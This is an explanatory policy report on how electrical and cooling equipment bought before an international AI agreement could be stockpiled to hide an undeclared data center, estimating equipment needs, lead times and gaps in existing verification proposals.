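# Transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment bought before an AI agreement: the stockpiling problem and how to account for it

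## Why an AI agreement would count transformers and cooling equipment

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised chips in data centers, and every large data center needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment. A few researchers who study how governments could verify an agreement limiting AI have suggested using information about this equipment as one check among many. A government that hides a data center still has to obtain the equipment for it, and orders that don't match any reported site would give other parties a reason to look further. Procurement monitoring means watching equipment orders, sales and shipments for signs of an undeclared data center, which is one that a party was required to report under the agreement but did not.

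Such monitoring would miss equipment bought before it starts. Suppose that monitoring starts on 1 January and a party takes delivery of ten transformers on 31 December. No monitor records the order, and the purchase breaks no rule because the agreement has not yet entered into force (become binding). The party can leave the transformers in a warehouse for a year and then install them at a site that it never reports. A stockpile is equipment that a party has bought and holds without a declared site that needs it soon. Governments usually negotiate for months or years before they sign, so a party that expects monitoring would have time to build a stockpile.

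No binding international agreement limiting AI computing is known to be in force as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues (2025) published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

### From the grid to the chip, and back out as heat

Discussions of hidden data centers often describe size in two units. The megawatt (MW), one million watts, measures the power a site uses. The H100-equivalent measures computing capacity relative to a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so a newer and faster chip counts as several units. An H100 alone draws about 700 watts, but with the rest of the server and the cooling included, 10,000 of them need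 roughly 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. The conversion between the two units changes as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so a fixed amount of electrical equipment can support more computing over time.

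Electricity reaches a large data center over transmission lines, often at 100,000 volts or more. High voltage keeps the current small, and small currents waste less energy in the wires. Carrying 10 MW at 138,000 volts takes about 42 amperes in each of a line's three conductors. At 480 volts, a common level inside American buildings, the same power takes about 12,000 amperes. A transformer converts between the two voltages. It has two coils of wire around a shared steel core, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages.

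A big site lowers the voltage of its grid supply in stages. First, a large power transformer in a substation at or near the site lowers the transmission voltage to between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers generally build them to order. A smaller data center may not need its own, because the local utility can supply it at the intermediate voltage from an existing substation. Building-level transformers then lower the voltage to the 400 or 480 volts that the equipment inside can use. They are about the size of a garden shed, and factories, hospitals and shopping centers use much the same models.

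Switchgear, which sits between these stages, consists of steel cabinets holding circuit breakers, switches, metal bars that carry the current, and relays that detect faults. Operators use it to route power and isolate sections for repair. During a short circuit, the breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second, before the fault can destroy a transformer or start a fire. Nobody could safely power a multi-megawatt site without it. Beyond the switchgear, batteries and generators cover interruptions in the supply, and power supplies in the server racks convert the grid's alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips need.

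Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), not megawatts. In an alternating-current system the voltage and the current can peak at slightly different moments, and part of the current then moves back and forth without delivering any useful energy. That part still heats the windings, so the transformer has to be large enough for all of it. The relation is

MVA = MW ÷ power factor,

where the power factor is the share of the apparent power that does useful work. At a power factor of 0.95, a plausible value for a data center, a 10 MW load needs about 10.5 MVA of transformer capacity, before the owner adds any spare units. An inspector who wants to know how many megawatts a set of transformers could serve runs the calculation the other way.

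Almost all of the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled data center, coolant flows through a metal plate fixed to the chip and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. This cabinet of pumps, filters and a heat exchanger transfers the heat to a loop of building water without mixing that water with the coolant, which is cleaner and more tightly controlled. The building water then flows to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that cools it and expels the heat outdoors. Some chillers use fans to blow the heat into the air. Others transfer it to another water loop that leads to a cooling tower, where evaporation removes it. Air-cooled servers don't need a coolant distribution unit, because fans move their heat into the room and chilled water carries it away.

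These differences affect how much a monitor can learn from an order. Scher and Thiergart note that some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling while some H100s are air-cooled, so a large order for coolant distribution units suggests dense modern computing in a way that an order for chillers does not. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the air-cooled chillers typical of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. They were considering what a satellite could distinguish, but anyone reading a manufacturer's order book would face the same ambiguity, including with transformers and switchgear, which are at least as ordinary.

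A data center cannot run without transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* puts electrical infrastructure at possibly less than 10 percent of a data center's total cost, and adds that a delay in any link of the power chain can halt the whole project. Buying this equipment early is cheap compared with buying the chips. But a stockpiler who has transformers without matching switchgear would still have to buy the switchgear after monitoring begins, and the monitor may see that purchase.

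### Purchases and holdings

Economists distinguish a flow, which is an amount per unit of time, from a stock, which is an amount that exists at a given moment. New purchases of transformers are a flow. The transformers that a country already has, whether installed or in storage, are a stock. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

holdings today = holdings on the first day + acquisitions since then − sales, exports and scrapping since then.

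Procurement monitoring measures the acquisitions. It provides no information about the holdings on the first day, and a stockpile is part of those holdings.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden site needs 20 building-level transformers. A party that starts with none must place 20 orders under observation, which an alert monitor might notice. A party with 15 in storage needs only five more, which may pass for routine replacements, and a party with 20 in storage needs none. Even a partial stockpile therefore helps to hide the site, because each stored unit means one fewer order for the monitor to see. Ten years of perfect records on new purchases would not reduce the monitor's uncertainty about how many transformers the party held at the start, except insofar as old equipment wears out.

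A party can get around purchase monitoring by using equipment it stockpiled earlier, but an accurate inventory would include that equipment. If the party has reported 20 transformers in a particular warehouse and inspectors have counted them, it cannot move them to a secret site without leaving a shortfall at the next count and having to explain where they went. The usual way to obtain an inventory is a baseline declaration, a party's first report under an agreement of what it already holds and where. The difficulty is then ensuring that the report is accurate, since a party that intends to cheat can leave the warehouse out.

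Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would need to be tracked down under an AI agreement even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. Much the same argument applies to equipment. Transformers bought before an agreement may be a shrinking fraction of all transformers, but the number that one hidden site requires does not grow with the world's supply.

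Scher and Thiergart describe locating chips at an initial point in time, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. Scher and colleagues would also collect the previous few years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Such records can be used to work out how much equipment already exists, and the same could in principle be done for electrical equipment. It would be harder in practice because transformers and chillers have many makers and a great many buyers unconnected to AI. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking data centers.

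### Where equipment appears in existing proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists "information from data center suppliers" among 15 mechanisms that would supplement its six main layers of verification. The main layers rely on features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and people who might disclose a violation. The paper suggests that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because such sites contain many specialised components besides chips.

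Baker and colleagues class all 15 mechanisms as supplementary because each seemed either highly limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention, even if governments implemented it well. Stockpiling is a good example of such circumvention, although their short entry on suppliers does not discuss it. But they add that trying to get around a weak mechanism can expose a party to a stronger one. For example, satellites would struggle to see an underwater data center, but building one might require hiring one of the few companies with the right experience, whose employees could talk. Someone who buys transformers years ahead likewise has to deal with salespeople, hauliers and warehouse staff. Those people may not find the order odd, though, since large buyers of electrical equipment have ordinary reasons to hold spares.

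In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest searching customs data for surges in imports of critical components that far exceed the known needs of declared facilities. Their main example is chips, but they also mention equipment and raw materials. This comparison can't be made before an agreement, because no facilities have been declared yet. The ways they list to evade customs analysis include making chips locally and using older chips. Using older chips resembles drawing on a stockpile, since neither requires new imports, but their list does not extend the idea to power or cooling equipment.

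Some checks would apply when a party puts its stockpile to use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a state's declared data centers with information about its electrical power infrastructure to find undeclared ones. It cautions that governments regard detailed knowledge of their grids as strategically sensitive. A LessWrong post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, lists upgrades to electrical and cooling infrastructure as signs of hidden construction, along with building permits, hiring and electricity consumption. Both methods would miss a transformer in storage but could detect it once it was connected to the grid, regardless of when it was bought.

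Koopmanschap and Barten provide the clearest map of where the gap lies. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

- preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that monitored chips do no prohibited work;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means tracking new chips into monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has reported.

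In their account, parties would declare most existing capacity when they join the regime, and detection would be used to find whatever remains hidden. If the tracking of new chips works, detection is needed only when a party joins, because no more chips can escape monitoring afterwards. The regime would then depend heavily on how complete the opening declarations are.

Stockpiled equipment fits poorly into this scheme. The party bought it before tracking began, so it is not a new acquisition. It is also not hidden computing capacity, because a transformer in a warehouse performs no calculations. It draws no power and gives off no heat, so satellites and electricity records will not reveal it. Only an opening declaration that covered equipment as well as chips would bring it into the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight existing proposals under their three headings, and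 none of the resulting categories is the purchase of electrical or cooling equipment.

The same survey suggests why purchase records may still be worth having. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detecting hidden capacity is the problem most likely to become intractable as dangerous AI requires less computing. They conclude that even now, nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Purchase records would add evidence that does not depend on seeing the building, provided they go back far enough.

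The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes power supplies and cooling equipment in its definition of "AI hardware", but it describes these as computer hardware and leaves open whether a substation transformer would qualify. Each party would have 120 days after entry into force to submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and would then update it at least every 90 days. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, but it does not have to list the transformers or chillers that serve them. The draft addresses stockpiling through limits on annual chip production. Published work appears to treat the stockpiling of electrical and cooling equipment only in passing, so most of the evidence below about its seriousness has to come from engineering data, trade figures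 and the record of earlier treaties, all gathered for other purposes.

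## How much equipment one hidden data center needs

The number of chips in a data center largely determines how much electrical and cooling equipment it needs, so a drafter can estimate how big a stockpile would have to be to supply a whole hidden site. A site with 100,000 H100s is a useful example because it is at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out today. The power figures below come from published sources. The equipment counts are calculated from those figures, not taken from anyone's reported inventory.

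### From chips to transformer capacity

Four formulas do most of the work:

IT power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server

facility power = IT power × PUE

transformer capacity in MVA = facility power in MW ÷ power factor

cooling load in tons = IT power in kW ÷ 3.517

IT power is what the servers, network switches and storage draw. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent to the IT power. A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal equal to 3.517 kW.

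The power per chip includes a share of what the server's processors, memory, fans and power supplies use. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, starts from the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server. That comes to 1.275 kW per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart round the total to 130 MW.

Two other sources suggest that 130 MW is a little low, because a large cluster also needs switches to connect its servers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, including the network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a Meta data center with a 150 MW budget for computing could hold 108,000 H100s along with the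 network and supporting servers, which implies about 139 MW for 100,000.

At a PUE of 1.2, the example site's 130 MW of IT power becomes 156 MW of facility power. Supplying that load at a power factor of 0.95 requires about 164 MVA of transformer capacity. Trane's *Built to Power Data Centers at Scale* assumes the same power factor in a 2026 design by the cooling manufacturer and its electrical partner, Eaton.

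There is more reason to doubt the PUE than the power factor. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of large AI data centers from satellite images and permits, finds that total facility power is usually 20 to 50 percent above IT power. The 96 sites in its data have a combined IT capacity of 15.1 GW and a total capacity of 19.6 GW, a ratio of 1.3. Published PUEs can also mislead because they are usually annual averages, while transformers must handle the peak load. Schneider Electric's *7,392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* is a reference design, a template that a manufacturer publishes for its customers. It lists an annual PUE of 1.12 in San Francisco and 1.15 in Dallas, but a peak facility power of 10.5 MW for 7.4 MW of IT load, a ratio of 1.42.

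With that ratio, the example site needs about 194 MVA instead of 164. Combining the lowest figures above (127.5 MW and 1.12) gives 150 MVA, and combining the highest (150 MW and 1.42) gives about 224 MVA. The 164 MVA figure is therefore accurate to within perhaps a third. An operator can also get more computing from the same equipment by limiting the power of each chip. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that cutting an Nvidia GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its performance by only 5 percent, so a site somewhat short of transformers could still do most of its intended work.

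### Transformers and switchgear

Two 100 MVA transformers are enough for a demand of 164 MVA, and just enough for 194 MVA, but most operators would want a third in case one fails. Schneider Electric's *56 MW (IEC), OCP-compatible, indirect air cooling, 55000 m2* (2016) describes a smaller design that also has a spare. Its maximum demand is 80 MVA and it has three 40 MVA transformers, so any two can supply the whole site.

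At the building level, 164 MVA divided by 3 MVA gives 55 transformers before spares. This can be checked against Meta's site, which has five buildings with four halls each. Each hall has three main switchboards of about 3 MW, which makes 60 boards for 150 MW of computing. Scaled down to 130 MW, that is 52 boards, close to the 55 transformers.

Other designs use more transformers. The 2016 Schneider Electric design gives each of its 36 computer rooms one 2.5 MVA transformer and no spare, because its intended customers can use software to move work to other rooms when one loses power. It still installs 90 MVA for 56 MW of IT load. At the same ratio, the example site would have 70 transformers of 3 MVA. The newer Schneider Electric design and Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* both specify four power trains for the computers where three would be enough. Applying that margin to 55 transformers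 gives about 74, with a few more if the operator also duplicates the supply to the cooling equipment.

A government building a hidden site might do without spares and accept more interruptions, because large training runs save their progress at intervals and can restart after a power cut. An inspector looking for stockpiles should therefore treat 55 as close to the minimum and not assume that the buyer would follow commercial practice.

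Each building-level transformer also needs a low-voltage switchboard to distribute its output, so the site needs at least 55 switchboards. It also needs medium-voltage switchgear. The 2016 design has three main lineups of this switchgear and six more across its two buildings.

### Cooling

The example site's 130 MW of IT power requires about 37,000 tons of cooling (130,000 kW divided by 3.517 kW per ton), or 74 chillers of 500 tons. The calculation uses IT power rather than facility power because most of the energy that chillers use is released outdoors with the heat they remove. Fans, pumps and electrical losses inside the building add to the cooling load. The newer Schneider Electric design has 22 to 27 percent more cooling capacity than IT load.

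The number of chillers depends heavily on their size. Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory* divides a campus into blocks of 102.4 MW and cools the liquid-cooled racks in each block with ten chillers of about 2,900 tons. The later design with Eaton adds one smaller chiller for air cooling and three that can stand in for any of the others, for a total of 14. Trane's almost identically titled *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory* uses air-cooled chillers instead, and needs about 40 of roughly 800 tons for the same block, before spares. Our example site could use 13 of the largest chillers, 45 medium ones or 74 small ones. A declaration form should therefore record cooling capacity in tons as well as the number of units.

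Warmer cooling water reduces the need for chillers, because water loses heat to the outdoor air by itself only when it is hotter than the air. If a data center supplies its computers with water at 15°C, it has to refrigerate that water whenever the weather is warmer. If the chips can accept water at 37°C or more, the water returning from them is hotter than the outdoor air nearly everywhere, so a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans) can remove the heat without refrigeration.

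The newer Schneider Electric design supplies 37°C water to the coolant distribution units that serve its AI racks. Outdoor fluid coolers remove the heat from that loop, and they also evaporate some water when the air is above 32°C. Chillers handle only the heat that the computers release into the room. Liquid carries away 87 percent of the heat from the AI racks but none from the networking racks, so roughly a quarter of the hall's total heat still goes through the chillers. Vertiv's design sends 28 percent of its heat into the air.

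If the example site held 130 MW of liquid-cooled chips and needed chillers for only a quarter of the heat, the number of 500-ton chillers would fall from 74 to 19. The operator would buy dry coolers or fluid coolers to remove the rest of the heat, so a monitor that counted only chillers would miss most of the site's cooling capacity.

The next generation of AI systems may need even fewer chillers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the company's Vera Rubin systems can use water at 45°C and that data centers need no chillers for them, according to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* is more cautious, describing outdoor coolers as sufficient for much of the year. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disputes the wider conclusion that data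 centers can do without them. Nvidia's director of data center cooling, Ali Heydari, told reporters that some climates may still need chillers for about 1 percent of the year, according to Business Today (2026). That is less than 90 hours. An ordinary operator would buy chillers to cover those hours, but one that could tolerate slower computing on the hottest afternoons might not.

Published designs for the same computers can also use different cooling equipment. For 7.5 MW of Nvidia GB300 chips, Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025) uses high-temperature chillers, while Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* uses fluid coolers. A low chiller count is therefore weak evidence that a site is small. Transformer capacity is a more reliable guide, because the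 chips need power whichever cooling system is used.

### Smaller and larger sites

The same method scales up and down almost in proportion. The last row assumes liquid-cooled chips with the same total power.

| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 13 MW | 130 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Facility power at PUE 1.2 | 15.6 MW | 156 MW | 1,560 MW |
| Transformer capacity | 16.4 MVA | 164 MVA | 1,642 MVA |
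| Site-level transformers | One of 20 MVA plus a spare, or none if the utility supplies an intermediate voltage | Two of 100 MVA plus a spare | 17 of 100 MVA plus spares |
| Building-level transformers of 3 MVA, before spares | 6 | 55 | 548 |
| Cooling load | 3,700 tons | 37,000 tons | 370,000 tons |
| 500-ton chillers for all the heat | 8 | 74 | 740 |
| 500-ton chillers for a quarter of the heat | 2 | 19 | 185 |

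The smallest site's facility power is about 50% higher than the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because they use a rounder figure for power per chip. On either figure, a large factory could plausibly order the same half-dozen transformers, so procurement monitoring is unlikely to identify a site this small by its electrical equipment, with or without a stockpile.

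The largest column overstates what a million H100-equivalents would need in 2026, because nobody would build such a site with H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, and that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million on 824 MW. At about 830 MW per million, the site would need roughly 1,050 MVA, or 350 building-level transformers. How much of this equipment a party could collect before an agreement also depends on delivery times, which vary widely by item.

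### Which equipment points to a data center

Most of the equipment in these totals has many other uses. The quantities below are for the 100,000-chip example.

| Equipment | Approximate quantity | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA transformers | 3, including a spare | Utilities, steelworks, refineries |
| 3 MVA transformers | 55 to 74 | Factories, hospitals, shopping centers, utilities |
| Low-voltage switchboards | One per 3 MVA transformer | The same |
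| 500-ton chillers | Up to 74 | Hospitals, hotels, offices, factories |
| Dry coolers and fluid coolers | Enough for whatever heat the design sends to them | Factories, power plants |
| Battery-backed power supplies of 1.5 MW | Up to 140 | Hospitals, telecom companies and chip factories, usually in smaller numbers |
| Coolant distribution units of 1.6 MW | Up to 82 | Almost nobody outside large-scale computing |

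The battery figure follows the newer Schneider Electric design, which has eight such units for 7.4 MW of computers. The 2016 design puts small batteries in the racks instead. Manufacturers' sales also show that the market for cooling equipment is mixed. *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Hot-Water Cooling Rattles Data-Center HVAC Stocks*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports a Barclays estimate that data centers account for only about 10 percent of Trane's sales, although those sales include much besides chillers.

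Large coolant distribution units are the most distinctive item, and they are new. According to Trane, the biggest units on the market handled 100 to 200 kW in 2022 and 2023, up to 1 MW in 2024, and 5 to 10 MW by 2026. A party can't have bought multi-megawatt units long before an agreement signed today, so a verifier would need only a few years of sales records to trace nearly all of them.

But a site can run modern chips without large coolant distribution units. Meta's data center has 83,000 GB200s, which need liquid cooling, in buildings designed for air-cooled computers. Ardestani and colleagues explain that Meta placed two cooling racks beside each rack of computers. These cool the liquid with air from the room, so the building needs no facility water loop for the chips. This adds about 3 percent to the power of the servers. Orders for large coolant distribution units are a good reason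 to ask questions, but a lack of orders is only weak evidence that a site has no modern chips. The extra cooling racks are also unusual equipment, and a declaration could cover them too.

A rule that covered only the distinctive items would be easy to apply but also fairly easy to get around. Extending it to transformers and switchgear would make it harder to avoid, but it would also apply to utilities, factories and hospitals. One compromise is to require declarations of ordinary equipment only above a certain capacity, and of coolant distribution units above a much lower capacity.

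### Stored equipment supports more computing each year

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a stockpile becomes more valuable to its owner as long as the equipment stays usable and the owner can get those chips.

Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a single Meta site with 150 MW could support either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, and that the GB200s would provide 1.9 times the total training performance from the same electrical supply.

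Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows the trend over a longer period. Google is expanding this Nebraska campus one building at a time, and Epoch AI estimates that each building adds 79 MW of IT power. The first opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The second added 48,000 later that year, and the third added 111,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to add 304,000 in January 2028 and a fifth to add 401,000 that July. The campus would then go from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. The campus average rises more slowly than the figure for new buildings because Epoch AI assumes the older buildings keep their older chips.

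The figures for the last two buildings are forecasts. Satellite images from May 2026 showed only cleared land where Epoch AI expects them to stand, and their computing capacity depends on chips that Google has yet to install there. The figures for the first three buildings are more certain. Across them, capacity rose from 40,000 to 111,000 H100-equivalents in a little over two years. That is growth of about 1.6 times a year, the same rate that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips in general.

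A stockpile sized for the example site, which has 164 MVA of transformers and 130 MW of IT power, supports 100,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s. It would support about 160,000 with the mix of chips at Abilene, and about 180,000 with those in Omaha's third building. If Epoch AI's forecast for the fifth building is right, the same transformers could support about 660,000 by mid-2028.

Changes in data center design could reduce this advantage. Trane and Eaton expect racks to increase from about 120 kW to 600 kW by 2027, and expect some operators to replace 480-volt alternating current with 800-volt direct current. Eaton also offers designs that keep the 480-volt supply and convert it next to the racks, so stored building-level transformers would remain useful. Cooling equipment is likely to become outdated sooner. A 100 kW coolant distribution unit from 2022 could not cool one of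 today's 120 kW racks, and chillers are needed less as data centers use warmer cooling water.

A threshold fixed in MVA becomes more permissive every year. If 164 MVA of unexplained transformer capacity is enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents in one year, and the computing power each MVA can support grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, then about 40 MVA is enough three years later. That is 14 building-level transformers instead of 55. An agreement could define its limit in H100-equivalents and have a technical body publish the conversion to MVA each year.

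## Whether a buyer could get the equipment in time

A party can stockpile only what manufacturers deliver before the rules start to apply. Lead time is the time from placing an order to delivery. For a large transformer in the United States, it has grown from about one year in 2021 to well over two. An agreement would also have a reference date, from which a party must account for its holdings and purchases. A party that starts ordering as soon as it expects an agreement can complete a stockpile only if

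longest lead time among the items it needs < time from expecting the agreement to the reference date.

For example, if a party orders a transformer in December 2026 and waits 128 weeks, a widely quoted US average, the transformer arrives around May 2029. If the reference date is in 2028, the party would have to manage without it, though it might already have everything else. How a treaty should treat orders still undelivered on that date is a separate question. The outcome depends on the lead time, which varies with the equipment and the buyer.

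### Lead times by type of equipment

The most detailed public figures on lead times are in *Making the connection* (2025), which the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie prepared with the trade association American Clean Power. In the second quarter of 2025, the average US lead time for power transformers, the class that includes the example site's 100 MVA units, was 128 weeks, down from 138 in the previous quarter. Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage, averaged 143 weeks (144 in some other accounts of the survey). A hidden data center would need one only if it had its own large power plant.

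Smaller equipment arrives much sooner. The average lead time was 44 weeks for switchgear and 46 weeks for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which stand at ground level in steel boxes. These transformers are the closest class in the survey to the example site's 3 MVA units. Their average had been 30 weeks one quarter earlier, so a single survey is not a reliable guide to future lead times. On these averages, a buyer who placed every order on the same day would have the 55 building-level transformers and their switchgear within a year, then wait more than a year and a half longer for the two or three large transformers.

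Buyers of the biggest units wait longer still. In 2024, POWER magazine reported a Wood Mackenzie range of 120 to 210 weeks for large substation and step-up transformers. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports waits of up to four years for large power transformers, based on a survey of industry leaders. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, from July 2026, gives a wait of three to five years for the biggest units.

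Much of the reporting in 2026 still relies on the mid-2025 survey. The Next Web and *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) both repeat its 128-week average. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) cites a newer Wood Mackenzie estimate of 18 to 36 months for data centers' electrical supplies in general. Switchgear may have become scarcer too, because The Next Web reports that some suppliers have sold nearly all their output through 2028.

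Wood Mackenzie's survey leaves out cooling equipment, and there seems to be no comparable public series for chillers or coolant distribution units. Anyone applying the timing rule to cooling equipment would need figures from manufacturers.

### How long buyers waited before the shortage

Published delivery times from before the shortage range from 8 weeks to 30 months, mostly because they mix different classes of equipment.

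The shortest waits were for distribution transformers, which utilities use to lower the voltage for homes and businesses. The US Department of Energy reports that lead times, particularly for this class, rose from three to six months in 2019 to 12 to 30 months in 2023. The department also cites utilities that waited two to four months in 2020 and 22 to 33 months in 2022, an average increase of 443 percent. An increase of that size on two to four months gives only 11 to 22 months, so the 22 to 33 months may describe the worse cases. By 2024 the wait was one to two years or longer, according to the department's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative*.

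The often-quoted rise in waits from six months to two years is also about distribution transformers. It comes from *Major Drivers of Long-Term Distribution Transformer Demand*, a report by the US national laboratory NREL, which found waits of up to two years, four times as long as before 2022. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, cite this figure for transformers in general. News coverage of their work, including Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, then repeated it without saying which kind of transformer it described. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026), gives a figure of 12 to 16 weeks for power and step-up transformers. This probably reflects the same confusion, because it matches the figures for distribution transformers.

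Power transformers took longer even before the pandemic. POWER magazine's 2024 article gives lead times of 30 to 60 weeks for that period, depending on size and whether the buyer regularly ordered a proven design. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* gives a lead time of 24 to 30 months for high-power transformers before 2020, which it attributes to the research firm Sightline Climate, by way of Bloomberg. Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* gives 24 to 30 weeks for 2019, so somebody may have confused weeks with months. A lead time of 24 to 30 months is too long for a typical power transformer but believable for the very largest units. The IEA's four years was twice the wait in 2021, which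 implies that the longest waits were about two years even then.

| | Before 2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 30–60 weeks; perhaps 24–30 months for the largest | About 50 weeks in 2021 | Over 100 weeks | 115–150 weeks | 128 weeks | 3–5 years for the largest |
| Generator step-up transformers | No separate figure | About 50 weeks in 2021 | Over 100 weeks | About 150 weeks | 143 weeks | No separate figure |
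| Distribution transformers | 3–6 months | Up to 22–33 months in 2022 | 12–30 months | 1–2 years or longer | 24–46 weeks for pad-mounted units | No separate figure |
| Switchgear | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | 44 weeks | Sold out through 2028 at some suppliers |

The figures for 2023 come from EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* and the Department of Energy. The 150-week figure comes from *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, an account of the market in 2024 by Schwartz, a Wood Mackenzie consultant.

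The older figures are also a rough guide to how long it takes to design, build and test a transformer when few other orders are waiting. If the average wait for a power transformer was about 50 weeks in 2021 and 128 weeks in mid-2025, roughly 78 weeks of the later wait were probably spent in the queue. A buyer who could skip the queue might get a transformer in about a year.

### Why the waits grew

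Demand rose faster than factories could expand. Wood Mackenzie estimates that between 2019 and 2025, US demand grew by 274 percent for generator step-up transformers, 116 percent for power transformers, 69 percent for three-phase pad-mounted transformers and 62 percent for medium-voltage switchgear. Data centers account for only part of this growth. Every new solar or wind farm also needs a step-up transformer, and utilities are replacing old equipment.

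Prices rose too. POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites Wood Mackenzie estimates that power transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019, step-up transformers 45 percent more, and some kinds of distribution transformer up to 95 percent more. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* reports inflation-adjusted increases of roughly 40 percent over a shorter period, 2020 to 2024, for both distribution and large power transformers. Schwartz estimates that manufacturers' margins on power transformers quadrupled after 2020, so part of the increase is profit.

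High prices are unlikely to deter a government, because this equipment is such a small part of a data center's cost. The supply problems are harder to solve with money:

- **Electrical steel.** Transformer cores use grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes little energy. Only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it in the United States.
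- **Copper.** The windings need copper wire made to particular specifications, and Wood Mackenzie reports that limited supplies of it have held up production.
- **Custom design.** Buyers usually order large transformers for a specific substation. The US power system has more than 80,000 types of transformer, according to Utility Dive, so a factory can't simply build a stock of standard units.
- **Labor.** Much of the assembly is skilled work. Utilities named shortages of workers and materials among their main problems in GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

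New factories take years to build. According to POWER magazine, a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina and an Eaton plant in South Carolina should start production in 2027, and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia is due by 2028. Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. It warns that the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers could grow over the same period because of industrial demand, including from data centers.

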